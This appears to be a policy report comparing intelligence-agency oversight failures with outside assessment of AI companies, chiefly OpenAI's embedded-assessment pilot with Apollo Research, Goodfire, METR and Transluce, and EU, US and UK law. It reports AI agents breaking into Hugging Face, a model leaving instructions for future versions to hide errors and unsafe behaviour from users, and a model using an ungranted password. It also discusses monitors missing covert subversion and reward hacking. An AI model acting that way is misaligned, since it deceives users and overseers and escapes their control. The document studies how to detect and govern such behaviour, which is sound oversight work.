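Intelligence agencies can shade their findings to please the politicians who read them. This resembles regulatory capture, but it benefits the agency's employer rather than the party the agency examines. The WMD Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence on Iraq, and the analysts all told it that political pressure had not changed their judgements.

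People do not reliably recognise or report this kind of influence, however, especially when they share the outlook of those they serve. The Energy analyst who helped write the estimate denied any pressure, but conceded that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme. A former senior intelligence officer said that Energy's position made sense politically but not on the substance. The President had also not authorised the Commission to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its inquiry left out part of the relationship that critics suspected.

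Pressure from managers after the war is better documented. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) recounts a case from the Commission's discussion of Iraq. A CIA analyst who was in Iraq in 2003 reported serious doubts about Curveball, but the agency was reluctant to admit that Curveball was a fabricator because of how this would look to its leaders and to senior officials elsewhere in Washington. The Los Angeles Times reports that analysts who argued for admitting the mistake were forced out of their jobs. An AI assessor that had publicly approved a model might be just as reluctant to withdraw its approval, even without pressure from the company.

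### The reforms and a later failure

According to The Washington Times (2004), the USA Patriot Act and a court ruling dismantled the wall in the months after the attacks, before the inquiries reported. In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the agencies. The head of the CIA had previously done this job, but he could not move money between agencies, and those under the Defense Department accounted for about 80 per cent of intelligence spending. The new Director had more influence over budgets, but the military agencies stayed within the Defense Department.

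The same law made the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together analysts and information from several agencies, permanent. It also required the Director to make sure policymakers were told when analysts disagreed, and to appoint someone to hear analysts' complaints of political pressure. A 2007 directive told analysts to describe how reliable their sources were and to distinguish evidence from assumptions. The agencies that collect intelligence also began to formally assess the sources behind each national estimate, which addresses the weakness that let analysts rely on Curveball. A 2009 directive told agencies to let analysts at other agencies find out what information they held, and set up a procedure for disputes over access.

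On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before, and the agencies also had fragments of intelligence about a plot from Yemen. A White House review published in January 2010 concluded that the government had enough information to uncover the plot, and that the main failure was in connecting and understanding the information rather than in collecting or sharing it. Analysts at both the CIA and the new centre could see the relevant reports.

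The Senate intelligence committee listed 14 points of failure in its own report that May. It found that the centre was not organised adequately for its work, and that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat. Removing barriers had therefore not been enough, because no one was required to look at the information that everyone could now see. One failure can't show that the reforms were useless, because plots that analysts stopped with shared information would receive much less public examination.

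### One agency or several

The reforms mostly moved towards unification. In *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence*, O'Connell (2006) treats the structure of the agencies, and of the congressional committees that oversee them, as a trade-off between unification and redundancy. A unified system can avoid duplicated work, settle disputes and make someone responsible for the result. A redundant system has another chance to catch a mistake and can preserve a view that the leading agency rejects.

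The cases support both sides of that trade-off. A single superior could have ordered "Dave" to answer the agents' questions in June 2001. But if the CIA had been the only agency studying the aluminium tubes, the estimate would probably have contained no dissent. The attempted bombing in 2009 shows a weakness of redundancy. The White House review noted that the CIA and the new centre had deliberately overlapping duties in analysing terrorism, which should have provided extra protection, yet both missed the plot. Free riding could explain the failure, but so could a shared assumption that the group in Yemen would not attack inside the United States.

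The FBI tried to avoid duplication by putting a single office in charge of each investigation, and New York handled all those involving Osama bin Laden. Other offices were often reluctant to work on cases that they did not control and got no credit for. New York's agents gained most of the FBI's knowledge of al-Qaeda, but other offices had little reason to investigate the group.

A government can unify some tasks and duplicate others. The 2004 law created a single Director but also required the agencies to carry out competing analyses. The equivalent for AI would be one body that can see every auditor's evidence and must follow up leads, and at least one other body that can examine the same evidence and publish a different conclusion.

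The choice also depends on which error does more harm. Under a one-report rule, the right cable in March 2000 might have started a search for Hazmi, but Curveball's story would also have been enough for action against Iraq. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the Gulf War of 1991 and were determined not to be fooled again, which made them too ready to believe Curveball. Wrongly delaying an AI model does far less harm than wrongly starting a war, so AI regulators can act on weaker warnings.

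### Adversaries and cooperative companies

Intelligence agencies study adversaries, who do not pay them, choose them or agree to their methods. Iraq, for example, could hide its activities from the agencies but could not pressure them by threatening to hire a more lenient one. The history of intelligence is therefore much better evidence about whether divided overseers combine their findings than about whether dividing them prevents regulatory capture.

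AI auditors depend on the cooperation of the company they study. When the company cooperates, they have an advantage over intelligence analysts because they can ask for a missing file or repeat a test. But the company can refuse, and auditors may become as deferential as the examiners at the New York Fed. They would then trust the company too much, whereas the Iraq analysts were too quick to see deception.

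An AI company is more like the foreign service that handled Curveball than like Iraq. The service cooperated and supplied most of the evidence, but it controlled access to its source. It told American officials several times that they could not meet him, and one reason it gave was that he spoke no English. The official who did meet him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well, but the CIA did not formally withdraw his reports until May 2004.

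## Outside assessors at AI companies: tasks, access and money

AI assessors can see only what a company agrees to show them. The fullest current example is at OpenAI, which has divided an assessment of its models among four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI announced the arrangement on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

OpenAI was under pressure at the time. Over the summer its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September.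 According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, so OpenAI could largely decide what an independent assessment would involve.

### Four organisations, four questions

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for models that covertly work against their developers. They want to know whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. The worry has some basis because, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training its model GPT-5.6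 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Goodfire will put interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to study the internals of models during training and help find and correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience". In Raji and colleagues' terms, this work is closer to expert help with a first-party audit than to a third-party audit.

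METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, which can include cheating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test the monitoring systems meant to catch misbehaving agents.

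Transluce will review OpenAI's internal evaluations rather than its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine how well those evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

OpenAI has therefore divided the work mostly by question, with only Goodfire's job defined by method. Apollo Research can run its own tests, read training records and monitoring alerts, and interview staff, so it can follow a lead from one kind of evidence to another without involving another organisation. The AI auditing experiments suggest that this is an advantage, since some investigators found a flaw only after learning from an internal tool what to ask about.

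The division leaves some areas uncovered. OpenAI says the first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they mostly exclude the public's use of released models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and alignment (whether models do what their developers intend). OpenAI's four assessments deal with monitoring and alignment, but none has agents' permissions as its stated focus.

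The table compares the main terms. A dash marks missing information, not the absence of a restriction.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether models covertly subvert oversight | Model internals during training | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and employees | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records, from one run | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
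| Duration | Four months | — | — | Six weeks |
| Payment | — | — | General policy of taking none beyond access and computing power | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| OpenAI approves the assessor's staff | — | — | — | Yes |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | — | One report, on released models only |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | — | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
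| Who gets the full findings | — | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | — | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

### Choosing the evidence

OpenAI controls much of what the assessors will examine. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's access covers agreed claims and particular models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but assessors will find it hard to judge why OpenAI withheld a document they have not seen.

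METR's task is less exposed to this kind of selection. OpenAI can't easily steer METR towards a harmless training run if the agreement names the largest one, and METR can take samples from across that run. But its assessment wouldn't cover a fault that arose in a smaller run, and a company that knew in advance which run an outsider would study could take more care with it.

The rules about conversations with employees are more restrictive. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo Research may interview, although Apollo Research can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter an employee who wanted to report something awkward.

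Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or it can be established independently. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule, because one employee may be misinformed and publishing rumors would be unfair. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was important.

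These restrictions could produce correlated errors. If OpenAI gave all four organisations the same incomplete account of how it uses a model internally, all four might miss the same problem, even if their methods differed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Reading these messages would partly address the problem, because staff write them for each other rather than for an auditor. The messages would also contain much that is unrelated to safety, which is presumably one reason OpenAI would rather not share them.

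### Who would put the findings together

The four questions depend on one another more than the separate agreements suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being deceptive, and that it passes OpenAI's tests for deception. If those tests catch 90 per cent of deceptive models and never flag an honest one, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to about 1 per cent. If they catch only 30 per cent, it falls to about 7 per cent. If Apollo Research reported that the model passed and Transluce reported on the quality of the tests, someone who read only Apollo Research's report could be far too confident that the model is honest.

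The same is true of monitoring. Apollo Research wants to know whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and will look partly at behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. If METR found that the monitors miss a lot of this behaviour, an absence of flags would be much weaker evidence that models had not attempted subversion.

Transluce describes its terms in detail but does not say whether its staff may discuss their findings with the other three organisations, or who would combine the results. Its agreement gives the complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that committee received full findings from all four assessors, it could do the work that Brundage and colleagues would give to a lead auditor. However, it would need the time and expertise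 to compare technical reports on different parts of the company, and receiving those reports would not by itself oblige it to investigate them.

Readers could combine the public reports, but restrictions on publication make this harder. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it learned that one of these models often cheated, the other assessors could not read about it in Transluce's report. They would have to hear about it from OpenAI or the committee, or from Transluce under some permission that its announcement doesn't describe. By contrast, the FBI agents who wrongly believed they could not share intelligence had some written procedures to consult.

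Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so it could finish collecting evidence while Apollo Research is still at work. Early findings about weak tests would help Apollo Research decide which tests to rerun. If each body publishes only at the end, the findings will come too late to help.

Transluce must send OpenAI its report before publication so that the company can request redactions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September also included time to fix findings before they appear. Software companies commonly get such a delay so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay makes less sense when the finding is that a test was badly designed or that managers ignored a warning. In either case, the economic argument about bribery supports giving the committee the full draft at the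 same time as the company, so that OpenAI never knows about a finding before its overseers do.

### Whether a finding can delay a model

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has a procedure for disputes about access, redactions and other conditions. Transluce can raise a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or it can go directly to the committee. This is a considerable advantage over the FDIC, which spent years asking for access to Washington Mutual from the agency that was refusing it. But the procedure covers only the conditions of the assessment, and Transluce does not claim any power to stop or delay a model.

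OpenAI's descriptions of the other tasks, as quoted by ITPro and Mowshowitz, do not include such a power either. So the pilot follows neither a one-report rule nor a unanimity rule. All four assessors could report a serious fault and OpenAI could still go ahead. Before it signed, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on development decisions.

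Publication can partly substitute for a veto, since a company may hesitate to release a model that an outside body has publicly called unsafe. But it works badly for unreleased models, the ones a company can still delay. Transluce can publish results only on models already released to the public, so a warning about the next model would have to work privately, through OpenAI's executives or the board committee.

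### The promise of employee-level access

The dispute over these terms began in September 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. But OpenAI, as quoted by ITPro, says assessors will get "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

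Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of assessors' teams in many cases, chooses which staff the assessors can speak to and sets different terms for each organisation. It also quotes METR's view, from October, that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions has. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

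Assessors can have different terms for good reason, since someone studying training records needs different material from someone reviewing a set of tests. But different terms also give the company bargaining power. If one assessor holds out for wider access, the company can offer the place to another that asks for less, much as Countrywide could move to a more accommodating supervisor. Common minimum terms would remove that option while still letting each assessor negotiate for extra material.

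Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied to critics that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations currently exist and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

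The point about standards is only partly convincing. Nobody had settled how embedded assessment should work, but detailed proposals had been public for two months. OpenAI's stronger argument is the risk to its secrets. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions a Reuters report that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. An organisation that works inside several competing companies could do so, even by accident. This risk justifies secure rooms, company laptops and waiting periods before an assessor's employee joins a competitor, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needs to choose whom the assessors interview.

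Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily let in four credible groups, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI linked the pilot to the White House Accord, which would be much easier to satisfy than the September pledge, and did not mention the pledge.

The November agreements let Apollo Research and Transluce tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. In this one respect, OpenAI's terms have improved since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report,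 while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood were not free to disclose those redactions.

The summer exercise also shows why a second visit matters. METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. WaMu's supervisors relied on the bank's word in much the same way. METR could check the repairs during its planned assessment of OpenAI's monitors, if the agreement covers the same system.

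### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, and outsiders have since examined at least one sensitive part of its work. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concern that the leading companies were getting close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation. An assessor with no power over a company can evidently influence public debate about it, at least when the finding is simple enough to explain.

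In September, the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also publicly supported embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's experience is a reason to wait for the details, since "employee-like access" became much narrower once the company had to put it in writing.

METR had already tried a different arrangement, in which one organisation examines several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the companies were making progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report.

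An assessor that sees several companies can apply the same method to each and notice when one is unusually careless, which assessors inside a single company cannot do. But each company approved which of its private information METR could publish, so a company with something to hide could take part and keep the worst of it out of the public report, though METR would know.

METR appears in nearly all of this history. It ran the comparison of companies, helped to test OpenAI's monitoring, investigated the Hugging Face incident, assessed Anthropic and will now carry out one or two of OpenAI's new assessments. There may be good reasons for this, since few organisations have the staff and experience. But if METR has a blind spot, it would now affect assessments at several companies, and the three other assessors at OpenAI can help only where their work overlaps with METR's.

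### Reading the records of the Hugging Face incident

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best recent example of how much work it takes to read records of AI systems' actions. The investigators were two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours in total, enough to read about one in eight of those items at one minute each. OTS spent more than 200 times as many hours on its 2007 examination of WaMu. A bank examination has a much broader scope than an investigation of one incident, and the AI investigators may have done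 further work elsewhere, but they could not have read everything themselves.

They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which their report acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in August that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He added that there were no good approaches for overseeing many AI agents working together.

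Human spot checks can limit the damage only partly. Suppose investigators take 300 random messages that an AI reader has cleared, read them carefully and find nothing wrong. They can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the cleared messages contain a problem, because a rate of 1 per cent would leave a sample of 300 clean only about 5 per cent of the time. But 1 per cent of 70,000 messages is 700, and if a single exchange explains the incident, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

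Investigators also have to read the messages together. An instruction that looks harmless by itself may be part of a plan that several agents worked out over hours, so investigators who check random messages one at a time could miss the plan even if they judge each message correctly. Following a few agents from beginning to end would show how those agents behaved, but would leave most of the other agents' messages unread.

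Using AI to read the logs could also lead to correlated errors. If the AI shared its training with the agents that wrote the logs, it might classify their abnormal behavior as normal. Two assessors who used the same model to read different records would be less independent than they appeared. They could use models from different developers and check where the results differed, if the company allowed outside software to process its confidential records. Transluce has permission to use some of its own tools on the models it studies, which is a modest step toward allowing outside software.

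All this supports having specialists in log review, since directing and checking thousands of automated readings is a distinct skill. It also suggests that a single visit after an incident is a poor arrangement. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. An assessor that already knew what OpenAI's records normally looked like would have more of its first two days for the review itself.

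### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It offers an outside standard for judging OpenAI's terms. The signatories want embedded evaluators to meet five conditions on independence, variety, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

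To keep evaluators independent, a company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Evaluators should control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. Transluce comes close to meeting these conditions. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and has editorial control, although OpenAI's right to request redactions is a large exception.

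To get a variety of views, companies should admit several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to disclose where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. OpenAI has chosen four organisations, but it gave them different questions, which makes it much harder to disclose where their conclusions differ. The most valuable disagreement would probably be between Apollo Research and METR, which will both look at training and monitoring.

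The transparency condition would allow only time-limited redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also allows redaction of "other non-public information". Assessors are embedded to see such information, so almost everything they learn is non-public at first. The agreement does meet the Forum's demand that evaluators can communicate directly with the company's board or a similar body, because Transluce can approach the Safety and Security Committee without going through managers.

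To be protected from retaliation, assessors would need funding that continues after an unflattering report and safeguards against lawsuits. Transluce's announcement mentions neither. A company can also retaliate by not inviting an assessor back, which safeguards against lawsuits would not prevent.

OpenAI's terms fall furthest short of the condition on access. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data (except customers' data), tools and premises as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk privately with relevant staff. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches it, which would not meet the requirement for private conversations.

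The Forum has also published a standard, AEF-1, that sets out minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. This would let readers compare assessments at different companies, but the standard can't make a company improve its terms. The letter calls for such conditions to become standardised and enforceable, though for now companies can decline them.

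Some of the signatories have an interest in the outcome, because they work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain work and influence if every company had to admit them. These signatories include Transluce's chief executive, two of its other senior staff and a member of METR's policy team, all signing in a personal capacity. Their arguments may still be right, and the experiments in Gujarat independently support the demand that an auditor's income should not depend on its findings.

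### Signs of dependence

Refusing payment removes only one route to capture. OpenAI will still cover Transluce's computing costs, provide its equipment and workspace, and decide whether there will be another assessment. The two organizations intend to carry out a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its report on the pilot at about the time it needs OpenAI's agreement to the fuller assessment, which it wants much more. METR has acknowledged a similar reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

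Apollo Research has a longer relationship with OpenAI. They have worked together on training meant to prevent covert misbehaviour, on how models behave when they know someone is testing them, and on models that come to favour whatever the grader prefers. This history should make Apollo Research a better assessor, because its researchers know where to look for problems. But Apollo Research may also have to judge methods it helped OpenAI examine, and its researchers may now share some of OpenAI's assumptions. Kwak's account of bank regulators suggests that such influence is hard for the people affected to notice.

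Goodfire's commercial position is the most unusual. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. The refusal is some evidence that its leaders value independence, or at least that they expect to do better without OpenAI. But OpenAI may make another offer, and Goodfire's leaders would probably keep that in mind when reporting OpenAI's faults. Since Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, the public mistaking its presence for an independent check is a greater danger than Goodfire misleading OpenAI.

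OpenAI's protocols have sections on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Such periods are sensible in a field where the most likely next employer for an assessor's staff may be the company they are assessing. But researchers with few other places to work may refuse to join an assessor if doing so closes off the best-paid jobs.

None of these ties proves that any finding is biased. The available reports are mild evidence against bias, since a captured assessor would probably have been more tactful. METR and Redwood reported serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, Greenblatt criticised the reliability of his own team's tools, and Transluce publicly disputed the idea that it would have an employee's access.

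However, companies may not mind criticism of this kind. OpenAI could fix the gaps in its monitoring and then take credit for inviting the people who found them. A harder test of an assessor's independence would be concluding that OpenAI should abandon an expensive training run, or that a model due for release the next week was not safe enough. Nobody has yet published such a finding from an embedded assessment at OpenAI, which could mean that the assessors were captured, lacked the necessary access or found no such problem.

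The critics' motives deserve the same caution. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to check its account of the terms but does not make that account wrong. Transluce's own announcement confirms several of the magazine's complaints.

Someone could show that an assessor was biased only by comparing its conclusions with the evidence. The Safety and Security Committee could do part of this by comparing Transluce's unredacted findings with the published version. If the public report left out serious problems unrelated to trade secrets, the committee would know that OpenAI had misused its right to redact, but it would not know what Transluce had failed to look for.

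A second assessor could find that out by repeating a random part of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Apollo Research, which already has people inside OpenAI, could examine part of METR's sample without knowing METR's conclusions. If Apollo found many faults that METR had missed, the two might still just differ in skill. Skill would be a much weaker explanation if the misses all favored OpenAI.

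## Public bodies and AI law: who is given which task

Unlike the assessors at OpenAI, a public body may have a legal right to see information a company would rather withhold, and the power to act on what it finds. The laws that create these rights and powers divide oversight mostly by product, company size or territory, and hardly at all by method.

### Models in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI models and for the products built from them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), oversees general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model to check whether the company has obeyed the Act, if the documents the Office has already requested are not enough to tell. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a danger large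 enough to affect the whole EU.

The Office must first consult the European AI Board, whose members represent the EU's governments. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Office a formal alert about a model. The Office doesn't have to wait for an alert, because Article 92 says it may investigate systemic risks "in particular" after one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* instead presents an alert as one of two triggers for an evaluation. Because the Office can act without an alert, it avoids the FDIC's problem at Washington Mutual, where the FDIC had to show that the bank was risky before it could examine it. The panel has less power than the Office. According to Springlex's copy of *Article 91*, it has to persuade the Commission to request documents from a company.

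*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, sets out what access the Commission can demand. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees, which is more than OpenAI has promised its assessors. With this access and its power to request documents, the Commission can combine all three methods of auditing in one evaluation.

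The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. This keeps the tests secret and prevents the company from working out how worried the evaluators are. But it also removes a record that a later inspector could have used to check whether the evaluators were thorough, so the Commission would need to keep its own record.

If the Commission begins proceedings that could end in a fine, the company cannot see the file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then has at least 21 days to reply, which gives it a chance to correct mistakes. It has no general right to see correspondence between the Commission, the scientific panel and national authorities. These rules resemble the earlier suggestion that overseers should file their findings with the government before the company sees them.

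The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. In judging their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A strict reading would count against METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all have agreements with OpenAI. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, and the Commission may decide that experience matters more. Otherwise, it could end up with experts who have never worked inside an AI company. The company can object to an expert but has no veto, whereas OpenAI has one over Transluce's staff.

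The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings start, if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage. However, the same institution investigates, decides and punishes. If a company captured the AI Office, the scientific panel could still raise an alert and a court could still review a decision, but no other evaluator would have the same right to inspect the model.

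### Products and their records

Which body supervises an AI product depends on who made it and what it is for. The AI Office has had sole charge of some AI products since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that these are mainly products whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Office also covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions are goods with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and AI that police, border authorities, courts and financial institutions use. National authorities supervise these, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

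When a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a French firm builds a recruitment tool on the same model, a French authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the tool treats applicants unfairly, the cause may lie in either. The original Act let a national authority ask the AI Office for help if it couldn't get the information it needed about a model. The Act also requires governments to help their product authorities coordinate with other regulators, according to a copy of *Article 74* from before the 2026 amendments. Both arrangements depend on somebody thinking to ask, and the French authority might never ask about the model if the tool's maker blamed its own data.

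The Act comes closest to dividing work by method in its rules on logs. Under *Article 12*, high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, must be able to record events automatically. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 19*, and must give an authority access to them on reasoned request under *Article 21*. The authority that supervises the product reads the logs, and there is no separate body for this task. If the authority learns of a fault a year later, the relevant logs may no longer exist.

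According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these duties do not begin until December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated goods. They apply to high-risk products, not to a company's own experiments with an unreleased model. In this report's opening example, staff logs showed a model using a password nobody had given it. These articles would not require the company to keep such logs, although the AI Office could ask for any that existed.

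Some high-risk products also need a certificate from a notified body before they go on sale. Notified bodies are often private firms that a government has approved, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. This is uncomfortably like the old system in Gujarat, although a notified body can lose its approval for bad work.

### American states and the federal government

American states divide oversight mainly by company size. SB 53, a California law of 2025, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect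 on 1 January 2027, has a similar threshold and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies covered by the act will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Under both laws, officials read what companies send them rather than testing models themselves. Officials who read only a company's own account will struggle to tell a safe company from a careless one that writes well.

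In September 2026 California passed two laws about evaluators. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether companies should have to admit embedded evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate audit. California therefore started to regulate auditors before deciding what an audit must include.

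Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who supported both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators were saying to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". A registry may expose an evaluator's conflicts of interest, but it won't relieve this pressure while companies choose whom to admit. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. This would copy Gujarat's system of central payment, but evaluators would still depend on companies for access.

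Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that when audits are compulsory, companies that only want to meet the legal requirement tend to do the minimum. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent testing for show. Gujarat's experience suggests both have a point, since its audits were compulsory but mostly worthless until someone checked them.

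Congress has been slower. The Frontier Act, a bill to require testing of AI models, has some support in both parties, and in September one of its Democratic supporters, Ted Lieu, called for a committee vote. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with companies, and the White House Accord is also voluntary. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A company facing several state regulators may not need to influence each of them if it can persuade the federal government to replace the state laws with one weak rule.

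### Testing without enforcement in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has more technical skill than most regulators but less power. It tests advanced models before and after release, and it also studies ways of looking inside them, as in its sandbagging game. It works by agreement with companies, since it has no legal right to see a model and can't fine a company or stop a release.

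Other British regulators supervise AI products in their own fields, such as medicine, finance and data protection. Suppose the Institute finds a fault in a model that a medical product uses. The medicines regulator could act against the product, but neither body could order the developer to fix the model for everyone else. The Institute might also have promised the developer to keep the finding confidential.

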